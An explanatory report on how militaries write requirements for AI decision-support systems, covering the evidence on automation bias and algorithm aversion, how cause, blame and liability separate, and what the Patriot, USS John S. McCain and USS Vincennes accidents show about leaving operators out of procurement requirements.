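# Who is at fault when defence requirements overlook how operators will use an AI system

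## How does a military buy an AI system, and what is automation bias?

Defence procurement is how armed forces and defence ministries buy the weapons, software and services they use in operations. A purchase starts with a requirement, which is a written statement of what a system must do. A company designs the system to meet the requirement, testers check the system against it, and the military uses it to decide whether to accept the system or send it back. The customer is the military body that drafts the requirement and manages the contract. The developer is the company that designs or supplies the system. The operator is the service member who works with the system and accepts or rejects its output.

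Customers who buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually specify how well the system must perform, but often write little about how operators will behave once they have it. If the system makes a mistake, the operator goes along with it and somebody dies, several parties have contributed to the death, and it is not obvious which is at fault.

The question arises most often with decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options while a person makes the decision. One example is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in early 2026. That is about one target every minute and a half,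 though the time an analyst had for each depends on how many people shared the work. Witnesses told Congress at a hearing in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep such decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

### The six phases of a purchase

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides a typical purchase into six phases: assessing the operational need, specifying technical requirements, exploring suppliers and inviting tenders, evaluating bids and selecting a winner, managing the contract and delivery, and review. The details vary considerably between countries. This section illustrates each phase with an imaginary purchase, in which an army wants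 software that finds and labels military vehicles in drone footage.

The army starts by writing down what it needs. Its analysts can watch only a fraction of the footage, so someone has to specify what they should be able to do instead. In Britain this goes into a User Requirements Document. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts* (2022), a procedure for staff who run purchases, that document also contains the safety targets against which the ministry will later accept or refuse the system. In the United States, the armed services set requirements through a joint process, JCIDS, for 22 years. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy ordered it abolished in August 2025 and gave the job back to the individual services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*.

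Next the army turns the need into properties of a system. Goussac and Boulanin want these requirements to be "explicit, testable and contractable". The requirement "The software shall label at least 95% of vehicles correctly on an agreed set of images" meets all three conditions. "Analysts shall place an appropriate degree of trust in the software" meets none of them as written, which may be one reason why requirements about people, unlike those about machines, get dropped from these documents.

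The army then looks for suppliers and invites bids. The British ministry includes its safety targets in the invitation, and the bidders refine them and divide them among the parts of their design. While the ministry compares bids and negotiates, it is supposed to check that the bidders are competent in safety engineering. Throughout the process, only the ministry can decide how much risk to tolerate in return for a military capability.

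In the fifth phase, the army turns the requirement into a contract, which sets out what the supplier must deliver, what it must prove about the product, and who is responsible for which risks and failures. The army will have trouble holding the supplier to anything that appears in its own documents but not in the contract.

Most testing and acceptance also takes place in this phase. Developmental testing, done during design, checks that the system meets its requirements. Operational testing has real users try the system in realistic conditions to see whether it works for its mission. Developers and testers can both miss what the customer left out about people, because they work from the same requirements. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and technology, described the traditional final operational test of a military IT system as a check against an approved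 requirements document. They added that this approach works if the programme manager, user and tester understand the requirements in the same way. Similarly, in a partly redacted test plan for a sensor that images through walls, the UK Ministry of Defence took its account of how soldiers would use the device from the User Requirements Document, and it made the project's requirements manager responsible for maintaining the plan.

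Review closes the cycle, with the army looking back at how the purchase and the product have turned out.

This sequence developed around hardware. The US Air Force's F-35 programme dates from the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. With AI, the phases overlap and repeat because developers retrain and update their models after delivery, and a customer may be buying a stream of updates instead of a finished product. The version that operators use in month ten may not be the one that testers passed. Governments have also shortened the timetable. Britain now allows at most three years for a digital programme. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026, as Kane and Chaudhry describe it, requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release, and it set up a board that can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring that are not set by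 statute. The 30-day deadline leaves little time to find out how operators behave with a new model.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Suppose the vehicle software passes at 95%. What becomes of the other 5% depends on the analysts.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes users who watch the system and the task less closely and, in severe cases, follow a recommendation despite contrary evidence. This leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, as when the software labels a bus as a troop carrier and the analyst confirms it. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because no alert came, as when the analyst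 overlooks a rocket launcher in plain view on the screen because the software didn't flag it. A review of experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found both errors among people working with imperfect decision aids.

The word "bias" can mislead here. If a machine is right 95 times in 100, accepting most of its output is sensible. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that operators accept, and even a high rate does not by itself prove a fault in anyone's thinking. An analyst who sees only the software's label, with no image or second source, cannot tell a wrong label from a right one. Accepting every label may be the best that analyst can do, and the resulting over-reliance rate of 100% is then due to a defect in how the work is arranged.

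Kahn and colleagues sort the influences on automation bias into those that come from the user (experience, confidence), the technical design (the interface, the way the system reports its own state) and the organisation (training, procedures, doctrine). This matters for fault because the operator controls few of them. The developer designs the interface, and the military decides on the training and procedures. Automation bias can also occur without AI and away from the front line. Kahn and colleagues count the British Post Office scandal as a case of it. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because people in authority found mass theft easier to believe than a software error.

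Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. Kahn and colleagues discuss harm from a "bias against the automation" in the case of AEGIS, the US Navy's shipborne combat system. Kane and Chaudhry expect hasty purchases to encourage distrust as well as deference. Language models phrase their recommendations fluently and precisely, which encourages operators to defer to them. But if nobody has worked out where a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it.

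### Requirements on the machine and on the team

A figure such as "95% correct classification" is a requirement on the machine. The army cares about the decisions that come out at the end, and those depend on the machine and the analysts together. Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *r* the over-reliance rate, and *a* the share of right outputs that operators reject. If rejecting a wrong output puts the matter right, and rejecting a right one spoils it, then the share of final decisions that are wrong is

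*e* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *a*

In an example with invented rates, an AI system labels 1,000 images and gets 95% of them right, which leaves 50 errors. Analysts who accept 80% of the wrong labels let 40 of those errors through, and if they also reject 2% of the right labels, they add 19 more. The total is 59, so the team does worse than the system would have done alone. Analysts who accept only 20% of the wrong labels, and still reject 2% of the right ones, finish with 29 errors. If the first group instead used a system that was right 97% of the time, they would finish with about 43 errors, still well above the second group's 29 with the less accurate system.

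The 95% software meets the machine requirement with either group of analysts. A requirement on people and machine together might be for analysts using the software at their normal workload to identify 97% of vehicles correctly and accept no more than a fifth of its wrong labels. Both parts are useful. Analysts who rejected every label would meet the limit on over-reliance, but with a 95% machine they would be wrong 95% of the time. The formula is crude because it gives every error the same weight, even though a strike on a school bus is much worse than a missed lorry.

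Human systems integration is the engineering discipline of fitting a system to the abilities, workload and training of the people who use it, from design through to disposal. *Human Systems Integration*, an encyclopaedia entry by Schwartz, Handley and colleagues, traces the discipline to the US Department of Defense, which defined total system performance as covering "hardware, software, and human". The British name is human factors integration, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 912 Part 2* gives project staff guidance on it. The US Air Force has issued a *Human Systems Integration (HSI) Requirements Pocket Guide* to help its staff write clear human requirements into acquisition documents. Customers who leave the operator out of a requirement therefore already have the concept available to them.

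### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

An analyst has one minute to check a software label that identifies a van as a missile carrier. The analyst sees nothing wrong and confirms the label, and a commander approves the strike. The strike kills the driver, and the van turns out to have belonged to a water company. Asking who was "responsible" raises several questions at once. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them using a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

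Causing the death is the least demanding form of responsibility. Porter and colleagues suggest that something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The analyst's confirmation, the software's error and the commander's approval all meet this test. The customer's decision to ask for 95% and specify nothing about checking perhaps meets it too. An event can have many causes, and identifying one doesn't establish that anyone is at fault.

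On Porter and colleagues' account, moral blame requires more. The person must have been a cause of the outcome, been able in practice to act otherwise, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a duty or of the care that others could expect. Consider two versions of the analyst. One had only the minute, and a label with a single blurred image. The other could have opened a clear second image with one click but did not. Both caused the death equally, but the second analyst is much easier to blame.

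Accountability means having to explain a decision and face consequences for it, and it can come with a post. The commander may have to answer to an inquiry for the strike, and the inquiry may find that the commander acted reasonably on what was known. Writers use the word differently. Porter and colleagues apply "moral accountability" to people who deserve blame, while *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm and military human-AI teams, cites a list that puts being accountable under moral responsibility in general. Keeping accountability and blame separate is useful because a person can owe an explanation and turn out to be blameless.

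Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. To establish negligence in common-law countries, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Liability can also arise without blame. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for safety-critical AI, points out that this can happen even if the party who pays did nothing to cause the harm.

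Only the first of these questions applies to the software. It can be a cause, but no legal system treats it as a person, and Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot be to blame because it cannot choose to act otherwise. The remaining questions apply to people and institutions, and the answers depend heavily on what each one's job was. The operator confirmed the target. The commander approved the strike and may have set the pace at which the operator had to work. The customer wrote the requirement and left the operator out of it. The developer built what the customer ordered, perhaps knowing better than the customer how people treat such software. The tester checked the product against the requirement and passed it.

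## Can a buyer foresee that operators will over-rely on a machine?

Nobody deserves blame for failing to prevent something they could not have foreseen. If a customer leaves the operator out of a requirement and an operator later accepts a wrong output, the customer's blame depends partly on what it could have known about over-reliance at the time. Psychologists have measured over-reliance since the early 1990s, first with pilots and students, later with doctors, and in the past few years on military tasks. Most of their experiments find it, but the rates vary widely, and a large recent experiment with Israeli military personnel found that they relied on the machine too little.

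### Cockpits and clinics

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same simulated flying task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the same research, gives the details. Eighty students steered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

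Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, while students without it overlooked 3% of the same events. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

These students expected the aid to make mistakes and followed it anyway. On average they estimated its reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94%. A customer therefore can't assume that operators who know a machine makes mistakes will check it. The aid also raised the overall score from 83.7 correct responses out of 100 to 88.7, so anyone who looked only at that total would have judged it a success and missed what happened on the 12 events where it failed.

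Professional pilots have made errors similar to those of students in a psychology experiment, who have little at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false message about an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators of fire were available. The same pilots wrote afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% complied, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake, so automation explained much of the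 problem but not all of it.

Evidence from medicine suggests that a buyer of targeting software would be wrong to treat over-reliance as a problem peculiar to flying. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe drugs for imaginary patients, with one dangerous prescription hidden in each case. The students missed it in 49% of cases when they had no software to warn them, and in 78% when the software failed to flag it. When the software raised a false alarm about a safe drug, they withheld the drug in 64% of cases, against 7% without the software. The experimenters had told them to double-check the alerts, and they could open a drug reference from the prescribing screen.

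Experience reduces over-reliance somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they took to be a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The review cautions against applying these rates to practice. The AI was simulated, and after ten correct suggestions to build confidence, 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

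### Experiments on military tasks

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied reliance on AI in a military setting. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Among those who knew least about AI, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20%. It was 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people rely on it most, but the effect is modest, and the statistical models explain only a percent or two of the variation in who switched. Horowitz and Kahn also counted every switch, including those to the right answer, so their results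 show how much people relied on the advice but not whether they relied on it too much.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to future army officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, and 236 completed the test. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

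Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In eight of the nine conditions, participants then saw a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. These eight conditions varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the experimenters described that source as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong. In the ninth condition, participants got no advice and their first answer stood.

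Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9%. Civilians did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0%.

Both figures are lower than the over-reliance rate because the totals include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The experimenters assigned right and wrong advice at random, so about half the trials should have had wrong advice, and the rate within that half should be about twice as high. A regression on the wrong-advice trials alone, which also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, predicts a rate of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Even these rates probably understate how often participants accepted a wrong output, because they count only those who switched to the AI's wrong answer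 and leave out anyone who had already made the same mistake and felt confirmed in it.

Algorithm aversion appeared to be much more common. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of their trials, and civilians did so in 45.1% of theirs. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin infer that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice.

The real rate of aversion is probably a good deal lower than 45%. The study counted participants as following advice only if they switched to it, and the analysis seems to have included rounds where their answer already matched the advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 such rounds in total, close to the 516 trials analysed. If half of those came with correct advice, 229 rejections would mean that cadets refused correct advice almost nine times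 in ten. It is more likely that the cadet was often right the first time, the AI agreed, and the unchanged answer was counted as a rejection. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also warn that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

The comparison between the two groups has limits as well. The cadets were student volunteers who had not made a career of operating such systems. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools. Participants could not make errors of omission, because they could revise an answer only after receiving advice. It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI than the civilians, but in the regression, knowledge of AI did not predict errors.

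Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the source as extensively tested, although that label had no bearing on whether the advice was right. This should also worry a buyer, because a system that has passed its acceptance tests reaches operators with the same label.

Evidence from Israel suggests distrust of machines rather than over-reliance. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting decision-support system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published researchers' account of a similar experiment, perhaps the same one. Participants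 approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias, and they urge caution about a single study.

Given these results, a drafter should not assume that soldiers always defer to machines. But comparing human and machine sources does not measure how often people over-rely on the machine, because an officer can trust software less than a colleague and still accept most of its mistakes.

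Some evidence suggests that professionals over-rely on machines less than the general public does. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts do tasks from their own work, and the studies among the nine that did the same found much weaker effects. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. However, the pilots with the false fire message were also experts, so expertise does not always prevent over-reliance.

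### Accurate machines get less checking

Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed experiments in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A customer who worries about wrong outputs will naturally ask for a more accurate machine, which may make these errors more likely.

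The likely explanation is that people learn whether checking is worth the trouble. Suppose an analyst compares every software label with the drone footage. If one label in 20 is wrong, the analyst soon catches a mistake and has a reason to keep checking. If one in 500 is wrong, the analyst may check for a whole shift and find nothing while unwatched footage piles up. Most people would then check less and miss the error when it came. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) likewise describes higher accuracy as reinforcing trust until users stop evaluating the system's output.

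The experiments that Lyell and Coiera reviewed compared steady accuracy with varying accuracy, so they don't prove that each extra percentage point makes operators more careless. A more accurate machine also makes fewer errors, so operators may accept fewer in total even if they catch a smaller share. But a customer who raises the required accuracy from 95% to 99% has no grounds to assume that operators will catch the same share of the remaining errors.

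### Workload, display and training

It seems obvious that busy people check less, and the evidence mostly supports this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links lax monitoring to having other tasks that compete for the operator's attention. It found the problem in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not fix it. Lyell and Coiera add that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, if the machine's answer is hard to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when correction took extra effort. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched their answers more often in the harder rounds.

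Greater demands on operators do not always increase automation bias, however. When Lyell and colleagues interrupted their medical students, or gave them cases with nearly three times as much information, automation bias did not change. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an operator with an unreasonable workload may not be showing automation bias. Someone with no time to look at the evidence has no real chance to disagree with the machine, and a buyer can foresee that from the planned pace of work without consulting any psychology.

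The display also affects how much operators over-rely on an aid. Jovchevski and colleagues report that bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the operator's own analysis, and when it does not show a confidence level for each case. A review of 74 studies by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), which Ethics and Psychology (2026) summarises, lists similar remedies, including changing where advice appears on the screen and showing up-to-date confidence levels.

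Explanations are a more doubtful remedy. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations may even strengthen misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced users. The Israeli finding that explanations reduced aversion is consistent with this. If an explanation makes soldiers more willing to accept the machine's output, a buyer needs to know whether they also accept more of its wrong outputs. Romeo and Conti see more promise in designs that make users verify the answer themselves.

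Training is the usual remedy for over-reliance. Skitka tested it alongside other remedies in an experiment with 144 students on the flying task: an instruction to verify what the aid told them, the word "Verify" beside each of its directives, a second crew member, and training about automation bias itself. Only the training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong directives. Those who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives (43%), compared with 3.84 for those who had ordinary training. None of the remedies reduced the number of events that participants missed when the aid was silent. These results give a buyer little reason to expect that a second operator or an instruction in the manual will prevent over-reliance.

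Letting operators see the machine fail during training may work better. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which people who met errors in a first training session checked more later on. Making people accountable for their decisions has a mixed record. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt list emphasising accountability as a remedy, but when Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on pilots flying test scenarios, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but an order may not be able to create that feeling.

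### What a drafter could know

Ignorance is a weaker excuse the later the requirement was written. A drafter in the 1980s could not have read any of these experiments, but by 2012 there were 74 studies to review. Kahn (2025) points out in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that both the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and the draft text of the UN talks on autonomous weapons refer to automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, and a defence ministry in one of them would struggle to argue that nobody in government knew of the danger.

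Civilian regulators already treat over-reliance as foreseeable. The US road-safety agency examined crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs an attentive driver. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse of the system played an apparent role", according to a 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues. The agency faulted the design for failing to keep drivers engaged, and did not attribute the crashes to their inattention alone.

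The rate of over-reliance is harder to foresee. Depending on the experiment, people followed wrong advice about 8% or about 65% of the time, and the Israeli results suggest that on some tasks the greater problem is soldiers rejecting good advice. The rate for a new system will depend on its accuracy, its screen, the pace of work and the training, much of which does not exist when the customer writes the requirement.

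When an army wants software to label vehicles in drone footage, the person drafting the requirements can know before any company writes code that analysts will confirm some of the wrong labels, that they will probably confirm more if checking takes effort, and that an instruction to be careful will not solve the problem. The drafter cannot know whether analysts will confirm one wrong label in ten or six in ten. It would be unfair to blame the drafter for failing to predict that number, but failing to ask anyone to measure it is much harder to excuse.

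## What do past accidents show about requirements and operators?

Three American military accidents show how investigators dealt with deaths and decided whom to discipline, which experiments cannot show. An Army missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, a destroyer's crew turned into the path of a tanker in 2017, and a cruiser shot down an airliner in 1988. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that all three began with the way the military bought its software. The systems are older than today's AI, but two of them classified objects and presented the results to people with little time to act, a job that militaries now give to AI.

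### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at those it classifies as hostile. In semi-automatic mode, a soldier has to authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a soldier stops it.

*Patriot Wars*, by an Army Research Laboratory engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot (Hawley, 2017), traces the missile system's automatic mode to Safeguard. Safeguard was an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and letting a computer control the battle was a reasonable choice in a nuclear war. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, among many aircraft that are harder to tell apart. The Army included the automatic mode because Safeguard's logic was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Once an engagement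 had begun, the mode gave crews few chances to influence it.

Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to direct every step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was very pleased with the results, though outside scientists disputed them. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers, but it had no effect. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. By 2002 official guidance had made automatic the default mode, according to Kahn and colleagues.

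In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

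The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, lists many contributory factors. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its aircrew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through another battery and a poor idea of what else was in the sky. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, but the inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The battery's crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the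 software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Operational testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or included it in operator training, according to a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre that Ding cites.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before each launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the automatic mode on. On 2 April, in Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit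 the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from US Central Command. Operators at two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, the matching reports made all of them more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. The difference matters for blame because Central Command describes people accepting a wrong classification that seemed to have independent support, while Hawley describes an officer who gave the order without knowing, or having forgotten under pressure, that it would fire a missile.

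The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and at least eight of the engagements succeeded. The board also identified three shortfalls. First, the friend-or-foe query system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Second, batteries exchanged little information with other air-defence systems. Third, Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks and were a poor match for this war, in which the nine missiles came amid some 41,000 coalition flights over 30 days.

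Those figures show why a requirement about hitting missiles would not protect aircraft. If the software had recognised every missile and mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported nine real missiles and about four false ones over the whole war. Nearly a third of its alarms would have been for friendly aircraft, and a crew trained to trust every alarm would have fired at all of them. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which it said would take changes to software, displays and training.

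Kahn and colleagues treat Patriot as a case in which an organisation built automation bias into its own procedures, and the crews' training supports that reading. Automation bias describes the individual soldiers less well. The unwarranted trust in the system was mainly built into the doctrine, under which crews were not to wait. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, an unanswered identification query and no wider picture of the sky, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the display.

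US investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to stop the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. Raytheon, the prime contractor, does not appear in the British summary, and the Defense Science Board's summary names it only in a list of briefings. Neither summary criticises a buying office.

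A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. Hawley makes a more modest claim, that specialists can predict very well what kinds of error a design will cause, but not when or how often those errors will occur.

### USS John S. McCain, 2017

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. The destroyer's crew controlled the rudder and two propellers from touch screens, part of a bridge system for which the Navy had announced a contract with Northrop Grumman in 2008. According to Ding, the Navy modernised the system without consulting its own human-factors engineers. Replacing mechanical throttles with touch screens also went against those engineers' principles and Defense Department standards, so the department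 already had suitable rules that the programme did not follow.

The ship's commander, Alfredo Sanchez, was used to running the system in a backup mode, partly because some of its automated functions had been hard to understand during sea trials. This mode lacked the usual safeguard against sailors at another station taking over the steering by accident. That morning, Sanchez asked for two sailors to share the work at the helm, according to Professional Mariner. While the crew rearranged the controls, they accidentally transferred steering to another station.

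The helmsman thought the steering had failed, but it was available throughout, according to the investigators' findings as PortNews reported them. The crew then set the two throttles to different speeds without realising it, which pulled the ship to port, and a brief rudder movement from a station at the stern turned it further. The sequence took about three minutes. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

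The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* puts most of the blame on the Navy as an organisation. It gives the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The crew's failure to follow emergency procedures and the use of the backup mode contributed. The investigators also found that the touch-screen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision", according to a list of findings that PassageMaker reprinted. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* reports that they recommended the Navy apply a human-engineering standard, ASTM F1166, when it modernises complex systems.

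According to gCaptain, the bridge system had run for years without a major incident before the collision because sailors found ways to make do with it. Some regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and ignored fault notices because the display was hard to read. These workarounds were evidence that the system did not suit its users, but the Navy surveyed its crews about it only after the collision, and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

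The crew misunderstood which station had control of the ship. This was not automation bias either, because no machine gave them a wrong recommendation.

The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, and Sanchez pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018. Ding writes that the officials and organisations responsible for the software faced no such consequences. In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would keep working with Northrop Grumman, which would simplify the touch screens and add physical throttles.

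### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft appeared on its radar. The ship's Aegis system tracked and classified targets and matched weapons to them. Aegis's data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but crew members reported that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. About four minutes after the aircraft appeared, the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. Two missiles destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board.

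The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data and, like Congress, blamed the disaster mainly on human error. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. Investigators thought the crew had unconsciously fitted the evidence to this expectation. Kahn and colleagues also think that Aegis worked correctly and that the crew failed to recognise what it showed.

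Critics of the displays reply that accurate data is of little use if people cannot read it in time. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To work that out during combat, operators had to subtract readings taken at different moments, either in their heads or on paper.

Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the prime contractor, had asked for such an indicator in the mid-1970s. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, and he told Ding that the argument over the indicator ended in screaming. RCA's managers had some sound objections. The screen was short of space, more information might overload the operators, and the radar's beam was too wide to calculate the rate of change reliably. Jaffe's supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for the indicator. RCA had drafted the specification and sent it to the Navy for review, and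 the two sides then met once, for a few hours. Jaffe thought the underlying problem was that RCA's guidance from the Navy came from senior officers in the project office who had never operated such a system. The Navy had not asked the people who would use Aegis what they needed, and RCA treated the lack of a request as a reason to leave the indicator out.

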